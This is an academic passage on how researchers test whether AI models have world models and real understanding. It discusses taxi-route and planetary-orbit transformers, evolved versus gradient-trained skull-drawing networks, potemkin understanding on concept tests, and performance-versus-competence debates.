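The output is 7, as the researchers predicted, but the sum combines a number that the network never uses with one that never varies in normal use. Removing the direction wouldn't expose the mistake, because setting the sum to zero subtracts 1.5 from each of the two numbers and the output falls from 3 to 0. The direction also meets Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, since it responds to temperature and removing it changes the output. Yet the network repeats temperatures correctly using only the third number.

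Researchers can catch the error by copying the parts separately, as in the last three rows of the table. They can also check whether the altered activity ever occurs on ordinary inputs. Here the second number has become 2, which no temperature produces. Makelov and colleagues want further evidence before anyone concludes that a model uses the direction, though they don't reject interventions of this kind.

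Researchers are more likely to find a misleading mixture when they search a large network for any direction that has the desired effect. The directions that Saha and colleagues found could be such mixtures too. However, a double dissociation is hard to get by accident, since untargeted damage would tend to impair both tasks.

Even a sound intervention shows only that the system uses a state. Altering an entry in a lookup table also changes the answer to the corresponding question as predicted. To find out how general a representation is, researchers need to test the system on new cases.

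### A taxi model that couldn't take a detour

The Manhattan model that gave accurate routes but invented roads is one of several that Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They turned records of taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions through a network of 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitated traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random. None of the models received a map, and the test trips used pairs of starting points and destinations that hadn't appeared in training.

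The model trained on shortest routes passed the usual tests for having learned the map. It found the true shortest route on 97% of the new trips, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from the model's activity 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why one of those tests, checking that each next step is legal, proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full, so a tester has to look many moves ahead to detect that it isn't tracking the board.

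One test of whether a model tracks a taxi's position compares pairs of routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same onward turns are legal after either route, so such a model should accept the same continuations after both. With 1 as a perfect score, the models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, those trained on traffic routes 0.05, and those trained on random wanderings 0.50.

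The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of trips that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest routes | Traffic routes | Random wanderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
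| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

For the model trained on shortest routes, almost any real detour seems to have made the trip fail. Its training routes averaged about forty symbols, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. When the researchers replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, about a third of trips failed. The model had seen no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, but a driver with a map wouldn't have needed them.

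Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the directions of the model trained on random wanderings. The map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because adding errors to correct directions at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one. The model's errors didn't fit any possible city, yet it coped with detours far better than the other two models. A tester who looked only at the map would have underestimated what this model could do.

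The model trained on random wanderings was larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had far more training data. But size can't fully explain its better performance, because the model trained on traffic routes was just as large and did worst. The variety of situations in the random wanderings probably mattered more. Othello networks showed the same pattern. One trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

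### Orbits without Newton's law

A system can also show reach by learning a new task from a few examples. It has to guess at the cases the examples don't cover, and its guesses reveal what it has already learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test a model of planetary motion.

A transformer was trained to predict planets' next positions in ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. It was then given the true gravitational force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

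Next, they trained the model to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For comparison, they ran the same search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search returned Newton's law every time.

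They also taught the model 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states.

### Missing structure or a missing human theory?

A system could fail these tests because it had a different theory. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could predict the planets' positions very well without knowing what a force was.

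The search for a formula has the same weakness, because it was limited to formulas in the two masses and the distance. If the model's answers followed a simple formula in other variables, such as the shape of the orbit and the planet's position on it, the search could still return a meaningless formula, and a different one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues accept the general point that their method can't by itself reveal which world model a system has, because the tester must supply one.

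Asking about force raises a further problem, because even Newton couldn't have calculated the force on a light planet from its positions alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass makes no difference to its path around a heavy sun, since a greater mass increases both the pull and the resistance to it. When searching for a formula, Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by giving the model two force values from each test system. Only the distance changes within a system, so someone using Newton's law could calculate the other forces from those values. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the model still did badly. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, but the model's use of a different theory might.

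Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic fault inside the trained model. The original researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model each bin as an unrelated symbol. The model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. The best linear probe of the symbols' internal representations accounted for about 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points.

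This is better evidence of missing structure, because Kepler needed to know which places are close together as much as Newton did. It isn't conclusive, since the model might have stored the distances in a form that a linear probe can't read. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in principle.

They then changed the training. They gave a transformer exact coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the earlier positions so that it would learn to cope with small errors. They report that it learned to fit an ellipse to the whole path so far, as Kepler would have done. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force instead. The approximate equation for a short time step Δt helps to explain why:

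r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GMΔt² · r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape alone, so a network given only two has to calculate the bend. The simplified orbits that Liu and colleagues describe all use the same value of GM, which makes the calculation easier than in the original problem, where the sun's mass varied.

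The ellipse-fitting network would probably fail a test for forces, even though it has a compact and accurate description of the orbits. A fairer test would not depend on any one theory. Researchers could give a simulated planet a sudden push, show the network a few positions after the push, and ask it to predict the rest. The network would pass if it worked out the new path by any method, rather than continuing the old ellipse.

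The evidence suggests that the original model is missing structure, but the poor map of positions supports that conclusion better than the failure to find Newton's law does.

### Learning something new about Othello

The method Vafa and colleagues used on orbits depends less on a human theory when they apply it to Othello, because the tester only has to know which sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the rules of the game determine that. It makes no difference whether the network records the discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs".

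Researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 labelled examples. They then tested whether it gave the same label to other move sequences that reached the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, and one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. On a second measure, of whether the network told different boards apart, the scores were 0.62 and 0.84. Experience of the game had given the transformer no advantage on either measure.

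This result is surprising because Nanda and colleagues could read the board almost perfectly from the activity of an Othello network. But a network may use the board to find legal moves and still not rely on it when it learns something else. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Telling boards apart by their legal moves was enough for the original task but not for the new one. The test covered only 210 openings of ten moves each.

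### Two networks that draw the same skull

Some networks draw a picture one point at a time, taking in each point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning a colour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two such networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then randomly altered the networks that produced the parents to create the next generation. Visitors had no set target and could choose whatever looked interesting.

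To make the other network, the researchers first converted the evolved one into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it to match the skull by gradient descent, the usual method. After 100,000 rounds, the two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

These networks take only points on the picture as input, so the finished picture shows every output they can give. Testers can't tell the networks apart by their outputs, so they have to look inside them or see what happens when the networks change.

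Each neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted through the final one. Different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and the network seemed to calculate the two sides of the skull separately.

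Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing is held in disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another, as when changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves behind them. In a unified factored representation, by contrast, each regularity is represented once and independent features stay separate.

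The researchers suggest that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured entangled representations, an idea close to Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. They think the order of learning matters. Symmetry appeared in the evolved network's ancestors between the 20th and 36th generations, long before the skull did, and later changes built on it. The trained network had the finished picture as its target from the start.

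They tested the two networks with weight sweeps, gradually changing one weight at a time and watching the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In a similar network that drew an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the networks trained by gradient descent, the sweeps mostly distorted the picture.

### Who decides which variations are sensible?

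Kumar and colleagues describe the good variations as "human-recognizable" and meaningful. This brings back the likeness standard, because a change that nobody can name might count as a distortion even if it would help the network draw something else. Visitors to Picbreeder also shaped the evolved network by choosing the parents in each generation, so it would not be surprising if the result varied in ways that people like. The researchers published all the sweeps, so anyone can check whether the printed examples are typical, but that doesn't settle which variations count as sensible.

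Part of the evidence doesn't depend on taste, because anyone can reflect a picture, compare it with the original, and measure how much symmetry a change has destroyed. Symmetry is also a regularity in the skull image itself, since one half and a rule for reflecting it describe most of the picture. Still, preferring changes that keep the symmetry is a choice, since a network would have to break the symmetry to make other changes, such as giving the skull an eyepatch.

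A better measure would be how quickly each network learns a new picture. Researchers could choose the new pictures before looking inside either network. Some could be altered skulls, and others could follow mathematical rules unrelated to how people see faces. They would then count the training steps each network needed to reach the same error, and compare both with an untrained network to see whether having already learned the skull helped.

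Researchers could also train the networks on only the left half of a new skull and measure the error on the right half, so nobody would have to judge whether the result looked sensible. A network that uses the same information for both sides should get much of the right half correct without being trained on it. If the network calculates the two sides separately, training on the left half should do little to reduce the error on the right.

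The training method could still distort the comparison. Kumar and colleagues found that gradient descent got stuck when they used it to train the evolved network's original, irregular design from random weights. A well-organised network might therefore learn slowly because the method doesn't suit it. Researchers could reduce this risk by also training the networks through random changes and selection, using a measured error to select them instead of a human visitor's choices.

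The trained network may also be better organised than it looks in the pictures of its neurons. Saha and colleagues found separate functions in networks whose individual neurons seemed to mix them, and the same could be true here. Kumar and colleagues anticipated this objection and redrew the trained network's activity along the directions in which it varied most, but the resulting pictures looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights in random directions, which again distorted the trained network's skull but produced sensible variations of the evolved network's skull.

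Random directions are a weak check, though. If a few particular directions controlled the eyes and the mouth, a random direction would nearly always mix those with all the others. Searching for directions that each control one feature would be a stronger test. The random changes show a difference between the two networks, but they don't rule out useful organisation in the trained one.

### Looking for fracture in large models

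The skull networks are tiny, and each learned a single picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might make a network unify the two sides, but they leave this to future experiments. For large models, their evidence consists of hints from behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but in all three trials with birds it said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake.

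In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed in all three attempts to do the same with words in a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one.

These results come from older models and very few trials, and the failures have other possible explanations. For example, replacing a word can spoil the grammar of a sentence, which isn't a risk when replacing a number in a list. Better scores in later models are also inconclusive because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a newer model may have one general method for adding things up or just enough fragments to cover the cases that people try.

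Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found that models use rules of thumb for arithmetic, which fits the idea of fracture. But the model that Feucht and colleagues studied used the same neurons to add months and plain numbers, nearly the opposite of what GPT-3's trouble with geese suggests.

Saha and colleagues more recently found evidence that language models may be less entangled than they appear from their neurons. One set of directions tracked a sentence's grammar and another tracked its meaning, although the same neurons contributed to both. They checked this by finding each sentence's nearest neighbours along each set of directions and testing whether those neighbours shared its grammar or its meaning. The result shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not whether the model uses them separately or has several redundant mechanisms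 for the same job.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that training for accuracy alone systematically produces fractured and entangled representations. Such training does little to make a system's internal organisation match the causes at work in its subject. Thomas leaves experiments to later work.

An example from Kumar and colleagues suggests a more direct test. They argue that if a system has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in one won't carry over to the other. Researchers could teach a model a new arithmetical operation using only questions about prices, then ask it to apply the operation to weights and distances. If the model uses one mechanism for all three, most of the improvement should carry over. The researchers would have to check that the questions about weights and distances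 were no harder in other ways, such as their wording.

### The tests side by side

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an internal state | The state affects behaviour as predicted | The system doesn't use the state, or has another copy | The change may work through a path the system doesn't normally use |
| Give detours and other new cases | The system's knowledge reaches beyond its training cases | It learned patterns that hold only in familiar conditions | Easy cases may hide large gaps |
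| Teach a related task from few examples | New learning draws on the structure the tester chose | The system lacks that structure, or relies on another | The tester may be looking for a human theory |
| Vary the weights | Small changes preserve regularities | The representation is fractured, or the tester varied the wrong directions | People may prefer variations they recognise |
| Time the learning of new variants | The old representation helps with new work | The system can't reuse it, or the learning method doesn't suit it | The choice of variants may favour one system |

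## Correcting for exams written for people

Researchers often test language models with exams written for people, such as school tests, mathematics competitions and medical exams. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Melanie Mitchell objects that a machine's result on a human test "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". A machine might pass without the understanding that a pass would show in a person, or fail for a reason unrelated to the subject.

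### Why a few questions are enough for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out the assumption that makes a short exam work. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every relevant text into valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of all interpretations a person might have, and F_l is the set of all interpretations a language model might have.

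Nobody can check a person's verdict on every possible text, but people tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions that rules out all such mistakes:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

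Suppose a tester shows people some three-line poems and asks whether each is a haiku.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about snow | 5-8-5, about snow | 6-6-5, about snow | 5-8-5, about a bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No | No |
| The pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any three short lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any 17 syllables will do | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A machine's odd rule | Yes | No | No | Yes |

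If people had only the first three interpretations, the 5-8-5 poem about snow would be a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation would reject it. But some people probably remember only that a haiku has 17 syllables, and they would reject it too. The tester also needs the 6-6-5 poem to identify them.

The machine in the last row counts syllables in poems about nature but accepts any three lines on other subjects. It answers both keystone questions correctly, yet it accepts the poem about the bus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. They conclude that keystones are a valid test for machines if F_l = F_h, which means that machines can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

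How reliable a keystone is depends on how well the tester knows the mistakes people make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions and typical problems to pass exams without understanding much. If so, a correct definition isn't always a keystone for people either.

### Correct definitions, faulty use

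Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also classify examples, generate new ones, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

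In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme makes alternate lines rhyme. It then had to complete a line that should rhyme with "out", and chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhymed, it correctly said no.

The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is adjusted for chance, because a model that guesses yes or no will be right half the time. The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. A model that answered 45% of the questions correctly and guessed on the rest would get the same rate on average.

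The LessWrong critique halves all three failure rates to remove the adjustment, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classifying rate. For example, GPT-4o's failure rate for generating examples in game theory was 0.78, or seven out of nine, and doubling a whole number of failures can't give seven. So the models failed about 40% of the generating and editing tasks. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give 0.44 as the overall failure rate for classifying, but the rates they list for the seven models average 0.55.

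They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. This only modestly improved the models' chances of answering all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

### Would people have passed?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and support this with selected examples. The rhyme example is convincing, but it doesn't show how often people would fail across the whole set. The LessWrong critic also asks for a human baseline, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

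Some tasks required much more than understanding the concept. To show that it could use Pareto optimality, a model had to fill a three-by-three payoff table with numbers that were all different and produce an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the literary tasks, it might have to write about gratitude without adjectives and include the word "nectar". Someone who understood the concept could easily fail to meet one of these conditions.

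In game theory, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task they were scored on, while Claude-3.5 failed only about a fifth. Each model gave one answer per concept, so each figure rests on nine answers at most. For psychological biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The models chose the same answer as at least two of three psychologists 59% to 69% of the time, and this was counted as correct. Without knowing how often a fourth psychologist would have agreed with that majority, we can't tell how much of the models' disagreement was misunderstanding.

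The models date from 2024 and early 2025. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with people or with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence comes from *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which tested newer open-weight models on puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "above and below". A solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to new grids of coloured squares. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% right.

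The models solved a steadily smaller share of the puzzles as the researchers required more correct applications of the same rule. This resembles potemkin understanding, since one correct application didn't guarantee the next. But the models were of moderate size and not among the strongest of 2026, so the result doesn't show whether the strongest models have the same problem.

### Models that disagree with themselves

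A model that misuses a concept might have an unusual but consistent version of it, or no consistent version at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether each text it had written was an example. A model with a consistent idea of a slant rhyme should recognise the slant rhymes it wrote, even if poets would not count them as slant rhymes.

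On average, the models' answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 1.5% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. This test is useful for judging unfamiliar representations because it doesn't penalise a concept for being strange. But it can't show that the concept is correct, since someone who believes a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will accept their own poems.

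The researchers then automated a broader version. They gave a model questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever it answered one correctly, the procedure continued in four steps:

1. The model wrote five new questions about the same concept.
2. It answered each question.
3. It rewrote each answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it graded both the original answers and the altered ones.

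The model should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones. In one example, a Claude model correctly said that people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it.

The overall failure rate was 0.62 after the adjustment for chance, so about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call the failure rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when answering or when grading. The procedure misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer.

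That argument assumes that every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. But a model might understand what a cousin is and still fail to insert a real error, or approve nearly everything it grades. A model that approved everything would get half the grades right and score 1, the same as one that graded at random.

Grading can also depend heavily on the instructions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy as a grader fell from 99.6% with the basic prompt to 83.5% with the long one, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 97% with both. The 0.62 is therefore better evidence that the models were inconsistent than that they misunderstood particular concepts.

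### Does this restore the likeness standard?

Mancoridis and colleagues trust a short exam only if machines make the same kinds of mistakes as people. This differs from the likeness standard because it is a condition for trusting the exam, not for understanding the subject. In their framework, a system has the right interpretation if its interpretation, f, equals the correct one, f*, whatever its internal workings are like. A very unfamiliar machine could therefore have the right interpretation, while a person who believes that a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern has the wrong one, even though the mistake is a human one.

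Human-like mistakes matter because they let the tester ask fewer questions. Fewer questions would be enough even if F_l and F_h differed, as long as every mistake the machine could make were one that people also make, or the keystone happened to expose any mistakes that people don't make. If testers knew how a particular model tended to go wrong, they could write keystones for it, just as they could add the poem about the bus for the machine in the table.

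In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) similarly suggest designing tests around the problems particular to models. They question the assumption that researchers should measure models' capabilities in human-like ways.

The framework is also incomplete as an account of understanding. It covers only a system's verdicts, so a lookup table with the right verdict on every text would satisfy f = f*. It assumes that a system has a single interpretation, but GPT-4o offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then denied that they rhymed, so no single f describes both responses. For a system like this, it makes more sense to ask, as Beckmann and Queloz do, which mechanism produced each response.

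People decide what counts as a haiku, so f* for haiku has to come from them. For other subjects it comes from facts about the world, such as the layout of Manhattan's streets for the taxi model.

### Failing for the wrong reason

An exam can also underestimate a machine. Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying capacity to do it. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so that the term doesn't presuppose human knowledge.

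Millière and Rathkopf find that researchers usually apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. These researchers question whether a good score shows competence but readily treat a bad score as proof that competence is missing. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) writes that critics in linguistics have used the same distinction to dismiss language models, perhaps too early.

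A machine sometimes fails a test because of an auxiliary task demand, which is something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe an example from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's 2024 work on grammar. Researchers can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English. They can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it anything.

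Hu and Frank found that the results differed and that comparing probabilities often gave better ones. This supports the view that some models are sensitive to grammar but have trouble making explicit judgements about it. Many children likewise speak grammatically before they can say what is wrong with a sentence.

The finding also complicates the work on potemkin understanding, because classification and self-grading both test explicit judgements, and a model might use a concept better than it judges examples of it. That wouldn't explain the failures in generating examples, though, because that task required the model to use the concept.

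### Nested sentences

In a sentence such as "The dogs that the girl who the teachers know feeds bark", the reader has to match "feeds" with "girl" and "bark" with "dogs", despite the nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. One could conclude that the models hadn't learned how clauses fit inside one another.

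Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 that the comparison was unfair. As Millière and Rathkopf explain, people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. They also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human experiment.

This supports Lampinen, because a small change that made the conditions more equal removed the models' disadvantage. The examples may have taught the models the pattern, but people's training could have taught it to them too. The models could also handle deeper nesting, but nobody had tested people on those sentences, so the results don't show that the models could go further than people.

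### An alphabet in a new order

The dispute about letter analogies is harder to settle. If ABC becomes ABD, then MNO should become MNP, because the last letter moves one place forward. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or exceed average human performance on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. In an alphabet that begins R, D, M, X, G, if RDM becomes RDX, then DMX should become DMG. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded in 2024 that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

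Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without a tool such as code execution. Millière and Rathkopf add that people can look back at the printed alphabet, so the need to count may affect them less.

The drop in performance supports Lewis and Mitchell on one point, since the models' success with the ordinary alphabet didn't carry over reliably. The reply offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve analogy. But this defence is weaker than Hu and Frank's, because moving along the alphabet is part of solving the puzzle, while saying which sentence is better isn't part of using grammar.

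A tester can separate the explanations by asking the model only which letter comes after a given letter in the new alphabet. If the model answers correctly but still fails the analogies, counting isn't the main problem. If it answers wrongly but solves the analogies once a tool finds the next letter, counting probably is the main problem.

### When is an excuse for failure a good one?

A machine's defender could blame every failure on an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf limit this by requiring that the demand make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis until the defender names the demand and shows that performance improves without it, as Lampinen did for the nested sentences.

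Too little computation can also cause failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights, its top answer was "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.

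A system may also contain a good method that another mechanism disrupts. The network that learned to add on a circle had already formed its general method when it still scored poorly on new sums. Its memorised answers were interfering. A tester who looked only at the score would have missed the method, but someone who needed correct sums couldn't yet have relied on the network. Under the ability standard, it makes sense to credit such a network with a general method but not yet with reliable use of it.

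Models sometimes lose marks because the exam is faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked answers that leading physics benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed 63% of the cases they audited to errors in the benchmarks, and faulty grading was the main problem on two of the benchmarks. They concluded that the published scores substantially understate how well frontier models solve well-defined physics problems. But the AI agents they tested on several open problems in theoretical physics fully solved none of them, so the corrected scores are little evidence of whether the models can do original research.

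### Making the comparison fair

People and machines should receive the same instructions, examples and practice. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for example, gave 100 adults the same pairs of riddles it gave language models. Each adult answered six items without a time limit and briefly explained their reasoning. A similar study of potemkin understanding could recruit people who define each concept correctly, give them the same tasks as the models, and compare the failure rates.

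The two groups also need comparable resources, though not always identical ones. A person with the rearranged alphabet on the page can point at each letter, while a model may need a tool to keep its place. The tool mustn't do the part the tester wants to measure, just as a calculator would spoil a test of mental arithmetic. Testers should also report how much computation and which tools the model had. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out such details is really about "a testing configuration".

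Testers who don't know how a machine tends to go wrong should sample widely. If it gets 5% of cases wrong, ten random questions would reveal no mistakes about 60% of the time, and testers would need 59 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The questions also have to cover the whole range of cases the tester cares about, because asking only for poems about snow would not reveal an odd rule about buses.

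Finally, testers should check whether a system can both define a concept and use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) does something similar for beliefs, emotions and intentions. It compares a model's accuracy at identifying what someone in a story believes or wants with its accuracy at using that information, for example to predict what the person will do:

gap = accuracy at identifying − accuracy at using

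A gap near zero can mean that the model is good at both or bad at both, so the researchers also report the two accuracies. A model that scores 95% on definitions and 60% on using the information has a gap of 35 points and may be repeating what it has read about people. A model with those scores reversed would look poor on a test of definitions, but it can use the information far better than it can state it.

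## Weighing human likeness as evidence

Human-like representations could be evidence that a machine understands its subject, just as a fever gives a doctor a reason to suspect flu even though it isn't what makes the illness flu. Systems with such representations might understand their subject more often than systems without them, even if having one doesn't amount to understanding.

One reason to treat human likeness as evidence of understanding is the worry that unfamiliar dimensions will fail on new cases. People have used concepts such as ripeness and weight for thousands of years and in many places, so they have had many chances to notice when one misled them. A dimension that a network formed from a single collection of data hasn't been tested as widely, so it may fit every case so far and still fail on the next one.

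### Grue and the record of a concept

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this worry precise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". In an updated version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be blue, not green.

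Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things that someone examines before 2030 and to green things that nobody examines by then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". They would define it as "grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise". Comparing the rules' lengths doesn't help much either, because both rules are short and which is shorter depends on the language.

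Goodman's own answer was that "green" has a better record of use. People have often used it to predict new cases from old ones, and nobody has done that with "grue". He called this entrenchment, and he let new terms inherit some of it from established ones. But if our ancestors had always talked about grue things, Goodman's rule would favour "grue". Applied to machines, the rule would count against an unfamiliar dimension because people had never used it.

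A concept's record of use is better evidence if people would have dropped the concept had it kept failing. W. V. Quine, as Freiesleben notes, held that people have an innate capacity to judge which things are similar. Quine thought natural selection helped explain why this capacity works. Animals that grouped poisonous berries with safe ones left fewer descendants. This gives us some reason to trust human categories for berries, but much less reason to trust them for protein folding, which our ancestors never had to predict.

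A machine's dimension can build up a track record too. Suppose one has helped a network make correct predictions with different cameras, in different countries and over several years. Many bad dimensions would have failed under those conditions, and it doesn't matter that no person has ever used this one.

### Patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied why changes too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a picture of a dog for one of a cat. They distinguished robust features from non-robust ones. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let f(x) be the value of a feature for picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when someone alters every picture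 slightly in the most damaging way. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robust.

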